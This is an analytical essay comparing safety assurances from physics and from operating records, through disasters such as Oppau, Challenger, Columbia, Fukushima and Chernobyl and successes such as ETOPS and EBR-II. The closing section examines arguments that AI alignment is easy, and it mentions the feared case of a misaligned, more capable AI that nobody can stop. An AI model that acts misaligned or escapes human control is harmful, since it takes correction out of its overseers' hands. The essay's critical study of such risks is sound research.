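The record is weakest for faults that affect every car at once. Two cars in different cities usually meet different hazards, so it is reasonable to count their miles as separate evidence. But if a software update gave the whole fleet a dangerous fault, the cars could all start to fail on the same day, and none of the miles driven before the update would have tested for that fault.

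## Which assurances from records and fitted models failed, and which held?

By September 1921, workers at the chemical company BASF's factory in Oppau, on the Rhine, had used explosives thousands of times to break up fertiliser that had set hard in storage, and the fertiliser itself had never exploded. Kristensen (2016), in *A factual clarification and chemical-technical reassessment of the 1921 Oppau explosion disaster*, gives the managers' estimate as 20,000 to 30,000 safe shots. By the rule of three, 20,000 safe shots put the risk at no more than about 1 in 7,000 per shot. On the morning of 21 September, a shot set off several hundred tonnes of fertiliser. The explosion left 559 people dead or missing and destroyed much of the factory and the nearby town.

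### Oppau: a new way of drying

The fertiliser was half ammonium nitrate, which can explode, and half ammonium sulphate, which cannot. BASF knew about the danger, and in the winter of 1919–20 its chemists tested ten-gram samples by putting them into a hole in a lead block, firing a detonator and measuring how much the hole grew. Pure ammonium nitrate enlarged it by about 150 cubic centimetres, a mixture with 60 per cent nitrate by 35 to 39, and the factory's half-and-half mixture by 3. The chemists concluded that the fertiliser was safe to blast as long as the nitrate stayed well below 60 per cent.

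A year later the factory changed how it dried the fertiliser. Until then, mixing screws had turned the hot slurry in metal channels while air cooled it. The new process sprayed the slurry into the air through a nozzle. This made the product easier to spread on fields, but also drier, finer and looser. BASF thought only the recipe was important, and that had stayed the same.

German investigators later found that loose packing matters a great deal. In their tests, a half-and-half mixture of the two dry salts exploded more or less completely when they packed it loosely. British investigators packed the Oppau fertiliser tightly, believing this would help it explode, and could not detonate even 250 pounds of it. Physicists explained the effect only in the 1940s, when they worked out that a shock wave squeezes the pockets of air in a loose material and heats them enough to start a reaction.

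Spraying may also have separated the two salts. *Oppau 1921* (Hörcher, 2016), a review by a BASF author, suggests that about 100 tonnes of fine dust with extra nitrate settled at the edges of the silo, and that this dust exploded first and set off the rest. Nobody had measured the dust's nitrate content, and the material needed to check it was gone. A committee of the German parliament concluded that the cause "cannot be reliably determined", according to BASF's *100th anniversary of the Oppau explosion*.

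Kristensen corrects a common misunderstanding of the case, that the same procedure worked tens of thousands of times on the same material and then failed by chance. Most of the safe shots were in fertiliser dried the old way. In May and June 1921 workers fired 100 to 120 shots in spray-dried fertiliser without harm. The factory then fixed the nozzle in one position, and over an unusually hot, dry summer an even drier and looser deposit built up around it. Workers probably fired 13 shots in that deposit on 20 September, and the disaster came with the first shot the next morning. Thirteen safe shots cannot exclude a risk of one in five. (Hörcher calls it the second blasting operation since spraying began, which seems to leave out the shots of May and June, but the relevant record is short on either count.)

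The laboratory test had a similar weakness. The silo held about 4,500 tonnes, 450 million times the mass of a sample. Size matters because a detonation in ammonium nitrate can die out in a narrow charge, sometimes even one 10 centimetres across. The hole in the lead block was 2.5 centimetres wide. BASF never tested this mixture on a larger scale. Kristensen thinks larger tests might not have revealed the danger, but finds it hard to understand why anyone would blast a material that would be plainly explosive with another ten percentage points of nitrate.

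There had been one recent warning, though BASF apparently heard of it too late. In July 1921 workers at Kriewald, in what is now Poland, had used explosives to loosen pure ammonium nitrate in a railway wagon, and the explosion killed 19 people.

### Challenger: damage as a margin of safety

The space shuttle Challenger broke up on 28 January 1986 after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. All seven crew members died. Two rubber O-rings in each joint were supposed to keep the gas in. All 24 earlier shuttle flights had returned, and NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while the working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100.

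The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report, pointed out that the managers' figure implied a shuttle could be launched every day for 300 years with only one expected loss. The 24 safe flights in a row could not settle whether the managers or the engineers were right. The chance of such a run was 79 per cent if the engineers were right and almost 100 per cent if the managers were, so by Bayes' theorem it raised the odds that the managers were right by a factor of less than 1.3.

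A much longer record was available from nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets. A safety officer had counted 121 failures, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The shuttle used two such rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA answered that the rockets in the record had carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

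The shuttle's own flights also provided evidence of danger, because the O-rings kept coming back damaged. *An Accident Rooted in History*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, traces the problem to a 1977 test. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had calculated that pressure would close the joint, but in the test it opened the joint instead. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre called the design unacceptable in several memos, and an O-ring supplier told them that the gap was larger than any in its experience. In November 1981, on the second shuttle flight, hot gas burned part of an O-ring. The design allowed for no such damage, but as more appeared, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount they considered acceptable.

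Before Challenger's last flight, officials claimed a safety factor of three for the shuttle's O-rings. In the worst recent damage, gas had eroded a ring through a third of its radius, and in an experiment a ring had failed only when someone cut it through a full radius. Feynman objected that engineers include a safety factor to cover loads and flaws they cannot foresee. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

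NASA also had a fitted model of the damage. It assumed that erosion grew as the 0.58 power of the heat reaching the rubber, because that exponent best fit data on a similar material. The data points ranged from half to twice the values on the curve, so where the model predicted damage to a third of the radius, damage to two thirds would not have been surprising. The strength of the gas jet added more uncertainty, because it depended on unpredictable holes in a layer of putty.

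Feynman found the same habit in the shuttle's main engines. Cracks had appeared in turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, so NASA set 1,375 seconds as the limit for using them. The last inspection without cracks had been at 1,100 seconds, so the cracks could have started long before the limit. Some officials argued that only a broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, counted a cracked blade as a failure.

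Launching Challenger in the below-freezing weather that was forecast meant another extrapolation. The coldest previous launch had been at an O-ring temperature of 53°F (12°C), and that flight had produced the worst leak of gas past a seal. The commission's chapter *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* reports that Thiokol's engineers met the day before the launch and were adamant that the forecast was, in one manager's words, "way below our data base". Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that he had been comfortable flying with the known problem only in conditions like those already tried. Thiokol advised in writing against launching below 53°F, but its management withdrew the advice after NASA questioned it.

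Statisticians later fitted a curve to the O-ring damage on earlier flights and estimated at least a 13 per cent chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F (about −1°C), compared with about 2 per cent at 60°F. Their curve is also an extrapolation, but it could have been fitted the night before the launch and would have supported the engineers who opposed launching.

NASA had a procedure that could have stopped Challenger's launch. In July 1985, after one O-ring failed completely, NASA made the joint a formal constraint on further flights. The manager of the booster project waived it six times in a row, and the senior officials who approved the launch did not know the constraint existed.

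Feynman compared relying on earlier successes to playing Russian roulette. The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed, in a passage that Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes. She found that nobody at NASA thought they were gambling, because engineering analysis and repeated success had convinced both engineers and managers that it was safe to fly. Her account is fairer to the people involved, and it makes the case more worrying, since dismissing reckless managers would not prevent such a mistake.

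### Columbia: a formula 400 times outside its range

The shuttle's designers required that nothing fall off its external fuel tank during launch. On the first flight, in 1981, so much debris hit Columbia that workers had to replace more than 300 of its heat-resistant tiles. Foam insulation kept falling from the tank on later flights, and shuttles returned with an average of 143 dents. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), each safe landing made NASA's staff more inclined to see the foam as a maintenance problem.

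The largest pieces came from a ramp of foam near the front of the tank. In October 2002 a piece of about 240 cubic inches broke off the ramp and gouged one of the booster rockets. NASA decided to keep flying while engineers looked for the cause. The official responsible for the tank argued that foam had done no dangerous damage in 112 flights, including three on which the ramp was known to have lost foam, and that the risk had not changed. NASA's safety office estimated a 99 per cent chance that the ramp would lose no foam on the next flight. The investigators later reviewed all the photographs and found that the ramp had lost foam on 7 of the 72 flights with good enough images, or about one in ten.

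The figure of 112 flights is misleading, because only flights on which a large piece of foam came loose could test what such a piece would do. NASA knew of three such flights before October 2002, and any on which the piece missed the shuttle was not a test. Even if all three count, the shuttle would have had a 5 per cent chance of surviving them if large pieces destroyed it 63 per cent of the time, so by the usual standard the record could not rule out a rate that high.

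On 16 January 2003 a piece of foam from the ramp hit Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after launch. Engineers had about two weeks to judge the damage before the shuttle returned through the atmosphere. They turned to Crater, a formula for how deep a projectile digs into a tile:

p = 0.0195 (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) ÷ (S^(1/4) × ρₜ^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of the hole, L, d and ρ are the projectile's length, diameter and density, and V is its speed at right angles to the surface. V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S and ρₜ are the tile's strength and density. The formula began in 1966 as a way to estimate damage from tiny meteoroids, and engineers later adjusted it to fit tests with ice and foam. None of the test projectiles was larger than 3 cubic inches, whereas the foam that hit Columbia measured about 1,200 cubic inches.

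Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this result for two reasons. One was that the formula left out the denser layer at the bottom of each tile, a physical argument that had some merit. The other was that the formula had overestimated the damage in tests with small projectiles, but nobody had any evidence that it would still do so for a projectile of 1,200 cubic inches rather than 3.

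The engineers reasoned similarly about the hard carbon panels on the front edge of the wing. A second formula, fitted to tests with small pieces of ice, implied that a projectile would break through at any angle steeper than 15 degrees. On one possible path, the foam would have hit a panel at 21 degrees. Because foam is lighter than ice, the engineers judged that it would not break through. Some were uneasy about this, but the engineers did not analyze the panels further, and nobody fully explained the uncertainties to the managers in charge of the flight.

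A simple energy calculation would have shown how far they had gone beyond the evidence. NASA's original specification required the tiles and panels to withstand an impact of 0.006 foot-pounds. By the engineers' own estimates, the foam weighed about 1.7 pounds and was moving at about 750 feet per second, so it carried about 14,600 foot-pounds of energy. It struck at an angle of 20 degrees, and even counting only the motion perpendicular to the surface, the energy was some 280,000 times the specification. The calculation shows that photographs of the wing were worth having, though it does not prove that the foam made a hole, because shuttles had survived much harder impacts than the specification required. Engineers asked for photographs three times, and managers declined.

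Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven people on board. In July investigators fired a 0.76-kilogram piece of foam at a wing panel, and the result surprised even the people running the test. Warwick, a reporter for Flightglobal, wrote that the foam punched a hole 16 inches across.

While Columbia was still in orbit, Linda Ham, who led the management team during the flight, reread the argument for flying after the October foam loss. "Rationale was lousy then and still is," she wrote to a colleague. She was thinking about whether it would justify the next launch.

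### Fukushima: a short record of the sea

When the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) applied to build the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in the 1960s, it planned for a tsunami 3.1 metres high, the height a tsunami from Chile had reached at a nearby harbour in 1960. TEPCO later raised the figure to about 6 metres using a wider set of historical earthquakes.

Written and measured records are a poor guide to very rare events. If a huge tsunami strikes a coast once in a thousand years on average, there is about a 90 per cent chance that a hundred years of records will include none, and about a two-thirds chance that even four hundred years will include none. Yet the chance of one striking during a plant's forty-year life is about 4 per cent, which is very high for an event that could melt several reactors.

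Sand deposits provided a longer record. A great tsunami in 869 had left a layer of sand far inland on the plain around Sendai, north of the plant. In 2001, geologists led by Koji Minoura reported similar layers beneath that one and estimated that such tsunamis came every 800 to 1,100 years. In 2002, a government panel of seismologists warned that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off that coast. TEPCO's engineers applied the panel's assumption in 2008 and calculated that water could reach 15.7 metres at the site. The company treated this as a trial calculation, asked a society of civil engineers to study the method, and built no new defences in the meantime.

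On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake sent a tsunami of about 14 to 15 metres into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where the main buildings stood 10 metres above the sea. The water flooded the backup generators and electrical equipment, and three reactors melted down.

The Onagawa nuclear plant, further north and closer to the earthquake, survived a tsunami of about 13 metres. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had also begun with historical estimates of only about 3 metres, but it allowed for what its measurements might have missed. It took into account the tsunami of 869, which both companies could have known about, and built the plant 14.8 metres above the sea.

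### Twin-engine airliners: an extrapolation that held

From 1953, the United States generally required twin-engine airliners to stay close enough to a suitable airport to reach it within 60 minutes on one engine. The piston engines of the time failed often, and an aircraft that lost one needed to land before it lost the other. Jet engines proved far more reliable, and by the 1980s airlines wanted to fly twin-engine jets such as the Boeing 767 across the Atlantic.

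The FAA relaxed the limit in stages under ETOPS (extended-range twin-engine operations). It began to allow 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988. Each stage depended on how often crews at all the airlines using an engine type had to shut it down in flight. An airline that wanted 180 minutes also normally needed a year's experience at 120. In 2007 the FAA set out rules for going beyond 180 minutes, and in 2011 it approved some Boeing 777s for 330.

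The stages made sense because the risk of losing both engines depends on how often engines shut down and how far the aircraft is from an airport. If each engine shuts down r times per hour, a first shutdown in either engine happens 2r times per hour. If the aircraft is then T hours from an airport, the chance that the other engine fails before landing is about rT. If the failures are independent, the aircraft loses both engines about 2r²T times per flight hour.

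| Longest diversion | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine hours | Chance per flight hour of losing both engines independently |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 100 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 400 million |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 900 million |

The permitted distance nearly tripled, but the calculated risk fell by a factor of nine because the risk depends on the square of the shutdown rate. The figures are conservative, because an aircraft spends only part of a flight at its greatest distance from an airport.

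The FAA calculated the risk of losing both engines from the rate of single-engine shutdowns, which are common enough to count. An engine type with a rate of 0.05 per 1,000 hours would have 12 or 13 shutdowns in 250,000 hours, which is enough for a rough estimate. Nobody could have shown a risk of one in 400 million by counting double failures, because by the rule of three that would take 1.2 billion flight hours without one.

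Single-engine shutdown rates can predict the loss of both engines only if the two failures are independent. In 1983 a three-engine Lockheed TriStar lost oil from all its engines on a flight from Miami because mechanics had fitted a part to each one without its O-rings. The crew restarted one engine and landed. Single-engine shutdown rates would not have predicted this. Under ETOPS rules, airlines should therefore avoid having the same mechanic do the same job on both engines during one maintenance visit. The rules also cover other dangers of a long diversion, such as a cargo fire outlasting the fire-suppression system.

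These precautions have not removed every common cause. In 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 with 306 people on board leaked fuel over the Atlantic until both engines stopped. Its pilots glided to a runway in the Azores, and everyone survived. The formula leaves out this kind of event, much as a calculation from physics may leave out the most dangerous reaction because nobody listed it. But the feared accident, in which one engine fails and the other then happens to fail on a long diversion, has not brought down an ETOPS airliner in four decades.

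### Why did this one hold?

Whether an assurance held depended partly on the size of the step beyond past experience, but people can judge that size only if they know what to measure. At Oppau the proportion of nitrate did not change, so there seemed to be no step. During Columbia's last flight, someone recorded in a log that the foam was about as big as the piece that had come off in October. That made the event look familiar, although the October piece had hit a booster and this one had hit a wing. When airlines tripled the flying time to the nearest airport from one hour to three, the step was smaller than it sounds, because an engine runs in much the same way at either distance. The change mostly added hours of a kind that engineers had already measured. The exception was the harder work that the remaining engine does after a shutdown, which they could test on the ground.

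The Boeing 777 shows that understanding can sometimes replace a long record. In 1995 the FAA approved it to fly up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport before it had carried any paying passengers. Boeing and the engine maker had studied what caused shutdowns on earlier aircraft, designed against those causes, and run an engine through 3,000 simulated flights. This approval was a much larger step than going from 120 minutes to 180, and the assurance held. NASA, by contrast, did not know why some O-rings eroded and others did not, or why foam came off only one of the two ramps on the shuttle's external tank.

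The FAA and NASA also counted their warnings differently. The FAA counted each engine shutdown as a failure, even though almost every airliner that shuts down an engine lands safely and an airline could have presented each landing as proof that one engine is enough. This gave the FAA a rate it could compare with a limit, and an aircraft type whose rate rose too high could lose its permission. NASA could have done the same with burned O-rings and lost foam. The photographs it already had showed that the ramp was failing on one flight in ten.

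Oppau is the hardest of these cases to learn from, because the factory's own blasts had produced no near misses to serve as a warning, and even explosives experts did not know that a looser powder was more dangerous. Hörcher concludes that a factory should work out how a process change affects the material's hazards before making it. In 1921 that would have meant testing the new powder without relying on experience with the old one, and testing much more than ten grams.

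## Have assurances based on physical limits really held more often?

Of the twelve assurances compared below, the first six rest mainly on physics or a natural experiment, and the last six mainly on records or fitted models.

| Claim | Ground | Distance outside the evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bomb will not ignite the air | Energy balance | Nitrogen fusion rate unmeasured; a deliberately high value used | Held |
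| RHIC will not make a deadly strangelet | Theory; survival of the Moon | Gold nuclei instead of iron | Held |
| LHC black holes will not consume the Earth | Old white dwarfs | Within cosmic-ray energies | No harm so far |
| Castle Bravo will yield about 6 megatons | Calculated reactions | One lithium reaction left out | Failed: 15 megatons |
| The Earth is at most 400 million years old | Heat flow | Stiffness of rock over half a day applied to millions of years | Failed: 4.5 billion |
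| Starfish Prime's radiation will fade in days | Theory and earlier tests | Five times as high as Teak | Failed: it lasted months to years |
| Oppau's fertiliser is safe to blast | At least 20,000 shots; ten-gram tests | New drying process | Failed |
| Challenger's O-rings will hold | 24 flights; fitted model | Much colder than any earlier launch | Failed |
| Foam will not endanger Columbia | 112 flights; fitted formula | Foam 400 times larger than the test pieces | Failed |
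| No tsunami above 6 metres will reach Fukushima Daiichi | Historical earthquakes | Record too short for the rarest events | Failed: 14 to 15 metres |
| Twin-engine jets can safely fly three hours from an airport | Engine shutdown rates | From one hour to three | Held |
| Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers | 271 million miles | None, in the same cities | Held so far |

Three of the six assurances based on physical limits held, as did two of the six based on records. We cannot infer from these counts how often either kind holds, because the cases were hand-picked. Challenger and Columbia are well known because they were disasters, while another year of safe operation by a lift prompts no inquiry. Castle Bravo and Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age were included because they are famous mistakes in applied physics. To measure a frequency, someone would have to choose a population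 in advance, such as every safety case that reactor builders sent to regulators in one decade, and follow each case to its outcome.

AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* collects the five cases its author could find: atmospheric ignition, experiments that combine the DNA of different organisms, the RHIC collider, radio messages to possible extraterrestrials, and advanced AI. A reader suggested adding the quarantine of the Apollo astronauts.

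The essay's five cases cannot show which kind of assurance fails more often, because none of them includes a failure. Three ended without a catastrophe, and the arguments over extraterrestrials and AI are still unsettled. The essay compares the risk of extinction that scientists said they would accept, and does not count which assurances held. Scientists proposed a limit on that risk in three of the five cases. In each of the three cases where experts disagreed about the size of the risk, some scientists called for a moratorium.

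### Dangers that never existed

If air cannot sustain a nuclear fire, every assurance that it would not burn was bound to come true, however bad the reasoning. In 1945 someone could have argued that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere because centuries of explosions had not. That would have been a bad argument, since no earlier explosive came close to the temperature of an atomic bomb, but its conclusion would have held just as well as the one the physicists drew from their energy balance.

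The good outcome at Trinity is therefore almost no evidence that the physicists reasoned well. Zucker's later measurements are much better evidence, because they could have shown that the assumed fusion rate was too low. The colliders' safe operation is also almost no evidence that the reasoning behind their safety assurances was good, and if one of those assurances had failed, nobody would have survived to record it in the table.

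The assurances based on records mostly concerned dangers that everyone knew were real, such as ammonium nitrate explosions, rocket explosions and tsunamis in Japan. Assurances based on physical limits may seem to have held more often partly because the dangers they addressed were imaginary.

### Questions that physics can answer

People tend to offer a physical argument when physics can settle the question, so a better record for these assurances would tell us little about whether physical arguments are more reliable in general. Similarly, a surgeon who accepts only healthy patients will have a better survival rate than a colleague who accepts everyone, even if the two are equally skilled.

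The DNA experiments fall on the other side of this selection because, as AI Impacts points out, biologists lacked the theory to work out the risk as the Manhattan Project physicists had done. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg planned to put the result into living bacteria, but colleagues who feared an escape persuaded him to stop. Biologists agreed to a moratorium in 1974, replaced it with strict guidelines after a conference at Asilomar in 1975, and relaxed many of the guidelines over the following decades as they gained experience. Berg said in 2007 that they had overestimated the risks but had no data to go on.

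A physical bound would have been better, but none was available to the biologists, so they carefully built up an operating record. So even if physical assurances do hold more often, someone facing a question like Berg's would not necessarily have done better by looking for one.

### Sorting the cases after the event

Many assurances mix both kinds of argument, so the result depends on how we classify them. If we count the Starfish Prime forecast as based on records, since it may have relied on earlier tests, and drop Kelvin because the age of the Earth is not a safety question, three of the four assurances based on physics held, compared with two of the seven based on records. But the maker of Challenger's booster rockets had also calculated from physics that pressure would close the joint. If we instead move only Challenger to the physics group, three of seven assurances based on physics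 held (43 per cent), compared with two of five based on records (40 per cent). Each choice is defensible, and someone who already favours one kind of argument can easily find reasons for the choice that suits it.

In 1983 Boris Semenov, head of the nuclear safety department of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gave an assurance about the RBMK, a Soviet type of power reactor, that drew on both its design and its operating record. In *Nuclear power in the Soviet Union*, he argued that a serious loss of coolant was "practically impossible" because the water ran through more than a thousand separate circuits instead of one large vessel. He also called it an outstanding result that eight RBMKs had produced about 75 per cent of the electricity they could have produced at continuous full power.

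Three years later an RBMK exploded at Chernobyl. Knowing this may make us more likely to say that the Soviet engineers had trusted a record. If the reactors had run safely for another forty years, people might well have credited the design. A fair study would ask people to classify each assurance from the original documents, without telling them what happened next.

### EBR-II: a reactor that expansion shut down

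Two reactors in April 1986 make a better comparison than most of the cases in the table, because the danger was real in both and engineers had calculations as well as operating experience.

The Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) was a small reactor in Idaho, cooled by liquid sodium. On 3 April its operators twice cut off its cooling at full power. In one test they let the pumps that drove sodium through the core run down. In the other they stopped the flow that carried heat away to the steam generators. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) reports that both times the chain reaction died away without control rods dropping into the core or operators intervening, and that nothing was damaged.

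The reassurance concerned a real danger. Petrosyants (1986), in *The Soviet Union and the development of nuclear power*, lists earlier reactor accidents, including the 1966 partial meltdown of the Enrico Fermi reactor near Detroit, which was also cooled by sodium.

EBR-II shut down mainly because hot metal expands. As the core warmed, its parts moved very slightly further apart, more neutrons escaped without splitting a nucleus, and the chain reaction slowed. Engineers describe this effect in terms of reactivity, which they often measure in dollars. Power rises when reactivity is above zero and falls when it is below. Between zero and one dollar, the chain reaction can grow only with the help of a small share of neutrons that appear late, which leaves time to control it. Above one dollar it can grow without them, and the power can multiply many times within a second.

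As a reactor's power falls, its fuel cools and adds back some reactivity, which thermal expansion has to overcome. In EBR-II, going from full power to zero added 0.30 dollars of reactivity, and each degree Fahrenheit of warming in the sodium entering the core removed about 0.004 dollars. By this estimate, the sodium had to warm by about 75°F (42°C) to offset the added reactivity. In the test without heat removal, the reactor had shut down by the time the sodium had warmed by about that much.

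The type of fuel mattered. EBR-II used metal fuel, which conducts heat well and so runs only moderately hotter than the sodium around it. The oxide fuel in most reactors runs much hotter, adds more reactivity as it cools, and would have left the sodium hotter in the same tests.

After this calculation, the team worked up to full power in stages. Since 1974 they had been testing how the reactor's coolant behaved. They checked the feedback by changing the flow by up to 30 per cent and watching how the power responded. They then ran 19 tests in which the flow failed without an emergency shutdown. The first six, in May 1985, began at 16.7 per cent of full power, and later ones began at 50, 70, 90 and 100 per cent. After each test the team compared the measured temperatures with the predictions and made sure they understood any difference before going on.

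The engineers also identified ways the physical protection could fail. A control rod moving out of the core by mistake could add reactivity faster than expansion removed it, so they cut the power to the rod motors. If the pumps stopped too abruptly at high power, the fuel could overheat, so they rebuilt the pump controls to slow the pumps gradually. They also kept a special emergency shutdown ready in case the temperature rose too far.

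The team expected the fuel to get much hotter if the pumps stopped faster. For a full-power test in which the pumps took 300 seconds to stop, it predicted that the metal casing around the hottest fuel would reach at most 672°C. For one in which they took 95 seconds, it predicted a peak of 802°C, above the usual limit of 715°C. Before running the 95-second test, the team heated fuel in furnaces and deliberately ran some fuel in the reactor until the fuel failed, to find out how long it could withstand such temperatures.

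So the physical assurance was conditional. Expansion would shut down this reactor, with this fuel, after a loss of cooling, as long as the pumps did not stop too quickly. The tests did not cover accidents that begin with a rise in power, which Planchon and colleagues left for later experiments.

### Chernobyl: a reactor that steam drove upwards

On 26 April, pumps also ran down in Unit 4 at Chernobyl, where operators were testing whether a slowing turbine could briefly keep powering them. The U.S. Department of Energy describes the Idaho tests as deliberately creating the kind of conditions that destroyed "a lesser reactor" three weeks later. The comparison is only partly right, because the Chernobyl reactor was in a far more abnormal state than a sudden loss of cooling would explain. But the pumps slowed in both cases, and the reactors responded in opposite ways.

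In an RBMK, blocks of graphite slow the neutrons so that they can split uranium, while the cooling water absorbs some of them. Steam absorbs far fewer, so when the water boils, more neutrons are left to split uranium, the power rises, and more water boils.

Soviet engineers had known about this for more than a decade. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) includes the report of a Soviet commission that reviewed their measurements, which began at the first RBMK in 1973. With fresh fuel and many extra absorbers in the core, steam slightly reduced the reactivity. As the fuel aged and operators removed the absorbers, the effect became positive and grew to about five dollars, whereas EBR-II had needed to lose only 0.30 dollars of reactivity to shut down.

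The RBMK's designers also gave a physical assurance. They calculated that if the core lost its water, reactivity would rise by two dollars and then fall below zero, shutting the reactor down, so they did not consider how to stop it after a leak. A new calculation in 1980 found that reactivity would rise to five dollars and the reactor would run away. Chernobyl was therefore also a failure of a physical argument, one that available evidence had contradicted for years.

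Under normal conditions other effects outweighed the steam, and a rise in power tended to correct itself. But engineers had measured this only above half power. According to the commission, nobody had measured or even calculated the effect of steam at lower powers. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, gives the reactor's design power as 3,200 megawatts of heat, so there were no measurements below about 1,600. The operators had planned to run the test at 700 megawatts, but the power dropped unexpectedly and they could not get it back to that level. They went ahead at 200 megawatts, about 6 per cent of full power, and no rule forbade running the reactor that low.

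The emergency shutdown had a flaw too. Most control rods had a length of graphite attached below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a rod was fully raised, a 1.25-metre column of water sat beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out and briefly sped up the reaction at the bottom of the core. Lowering the rods all the way took 18 seconds. Later research found that with the equivalent of seven rods left in the core, less than half the required minimum, an emergency shutdown would add reactivity for its first eight seconds.

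Engineers found this flaw in late 1983, during the start-up of an RBMK in Lithuania and of Chernobyl's own Unit 4. They proposed several remedies, and nobody carried them out before the accident. The IAEA reports a widespread belief that the conditions in which the flaw mattered would never occur, but almost exactly those conditions occurred during the 1986 test.

The public assurances were much more confident. *Peace and Plenty in Pripyat* (Rylskii, 1986), published in a Soviet magazine two months before the accident, quoted a minister who put the odds of a meltdown at "one in 10,000 years". The plant's chief engineer said that safety systems would shut the reactor down within seconds even if the incredible happened.

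No operating record was long enough to support the minister's figure. By the rule of three, supporting it would take 30,000 reactor-years without a meltdown. The NRC counts 15 RBMKs in operation at the time, the first of which had started in December 1973. Even if all 15 had run since then, they would have had fewer than 190 reactor-years, too few to rule out a meltdown risk of about 1 in 60 per reactor-year.

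The record also contained warnings. An accident at the first Leningrad reactor in 1975 released radioactivity, and officials blamed a manufacturing defect. Experts who investigated it recommended a faster emergency shutdown, but the staff at Chernobyl never learned the real causes. Samoylov (1983), a KGB officer, had called the RBMK stations the most dangerous in use because it was practically impossible to add a protective shell around the reactor. The test may have seemed familiar, since the American Nuclear Society's *Chernobyl special report* (1986) mentions similar ones at the plant in 1982 and 1984.

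By the time the test began, the operators had withdrawn almost all the control rods, and the water entering the core was close to boiling. When they shut off steam to the turbine, four of the eight pumps began to slow, and more of the water turned to steam. The emergency rods then began moving down into the core. The IAEA thinks the rods were probably decisive, but says nobody knows for certain what started the power surge.

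The Soviet leadership blamed only the staff. So did Petrosyants, who ran the state committee for atomic energy, but he also wrote that the reactor had entered a dangerous state "not foreseen in the design calculations". In 1992 the IAEA shifted much of the blame to the design, though it still thought the operators had acted badly.

### A narrower claim

Engineers had calculated that both reactors would shut down safely, and both reactors had run for years. The difference was that the engineers in Idaho knew which conditions their calculation depended on and had tested it under nearly those conditions before each step. The operators at Chernobyl ran the reactor at a power far below any at which its behaviour had been measured, and did not know that withdrawing the rods made the steam effect worse.

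This suggests a narrower claim, that an assurance is likely to hold if the new case lies inside the tested conditions and people understand the mechanism that produces the result. Physical arguments often meet both conditions, because a good one identifies the quantities that matter. An operating record can meet them just as well, as the record of engine shutdowns did for airliners. Where people cannot measure a quantity, they can use a deliberately pessimistic value instead, as they did for nitrogen.

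The narrower claim fits most of the cases in the table, but it was drawn from those same hand-picked cases, and hindsight makes it look better than it is. The managers at Oppau, for example, would have said they were well inside the tested conditions. The two requirements are connected because nobody can be sure which conditions have to stay the same without some grasp of the mechanism.

A fair test of the claim would have people judge both points before they know the outcome. They could have done this for Chernobyl, because in 1985 an engineer could have asked how an RBMK behaves at 700 megawatts and would have found that nobody had measured it.

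## What do claims that AI alignment is easy rest on?

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend. The feared catastrophe is a misaligned system that is far more capable than people and that nobody can stop. By early 2026, several researchers who had worked on alignment were saying that it looked much easier than they had expected.

The optimists' reasons depend on how companies make systems such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Each system is built around a neural network, a formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights until the network is good at predicting the next word in a huge amount of human text. They then train it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The result is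 a fitted model, like the parent's line on the door frame but with billions of weights. No known physical law limits what it will do outside the conditions developers trained and tested it in, so the optimists can't offer a bound on its behavior.

Garriga-Alonso (2025) argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that the tools developers already have will probably be enough. Leike (2026), who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is more guarded in *Alignment is not solved*, but thinks the problem increasingly looks solvable. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that developers have far more power over a network than parents have over a child. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered an estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8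 per cent, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. The new figure assumes no further progress on alignment.

| Premise | Kind of evidence | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Models behave well unless someone pushes them not to | Operating record | Models whose work people can check |
| No model has written down a plan to take over | Operating record | Models that reason largely in writing |
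| Simple fixes work | Operating record | Faults that developers had already found |
| Alignment scores keep improving | Fitted trend | Six months of 2025 |
| Training acts on every weight, so it removes hidden plans | Mechanism | Theory of how networks learn |
| Models absorb human values from text | Mechanism | Networks pretrained on human writing |
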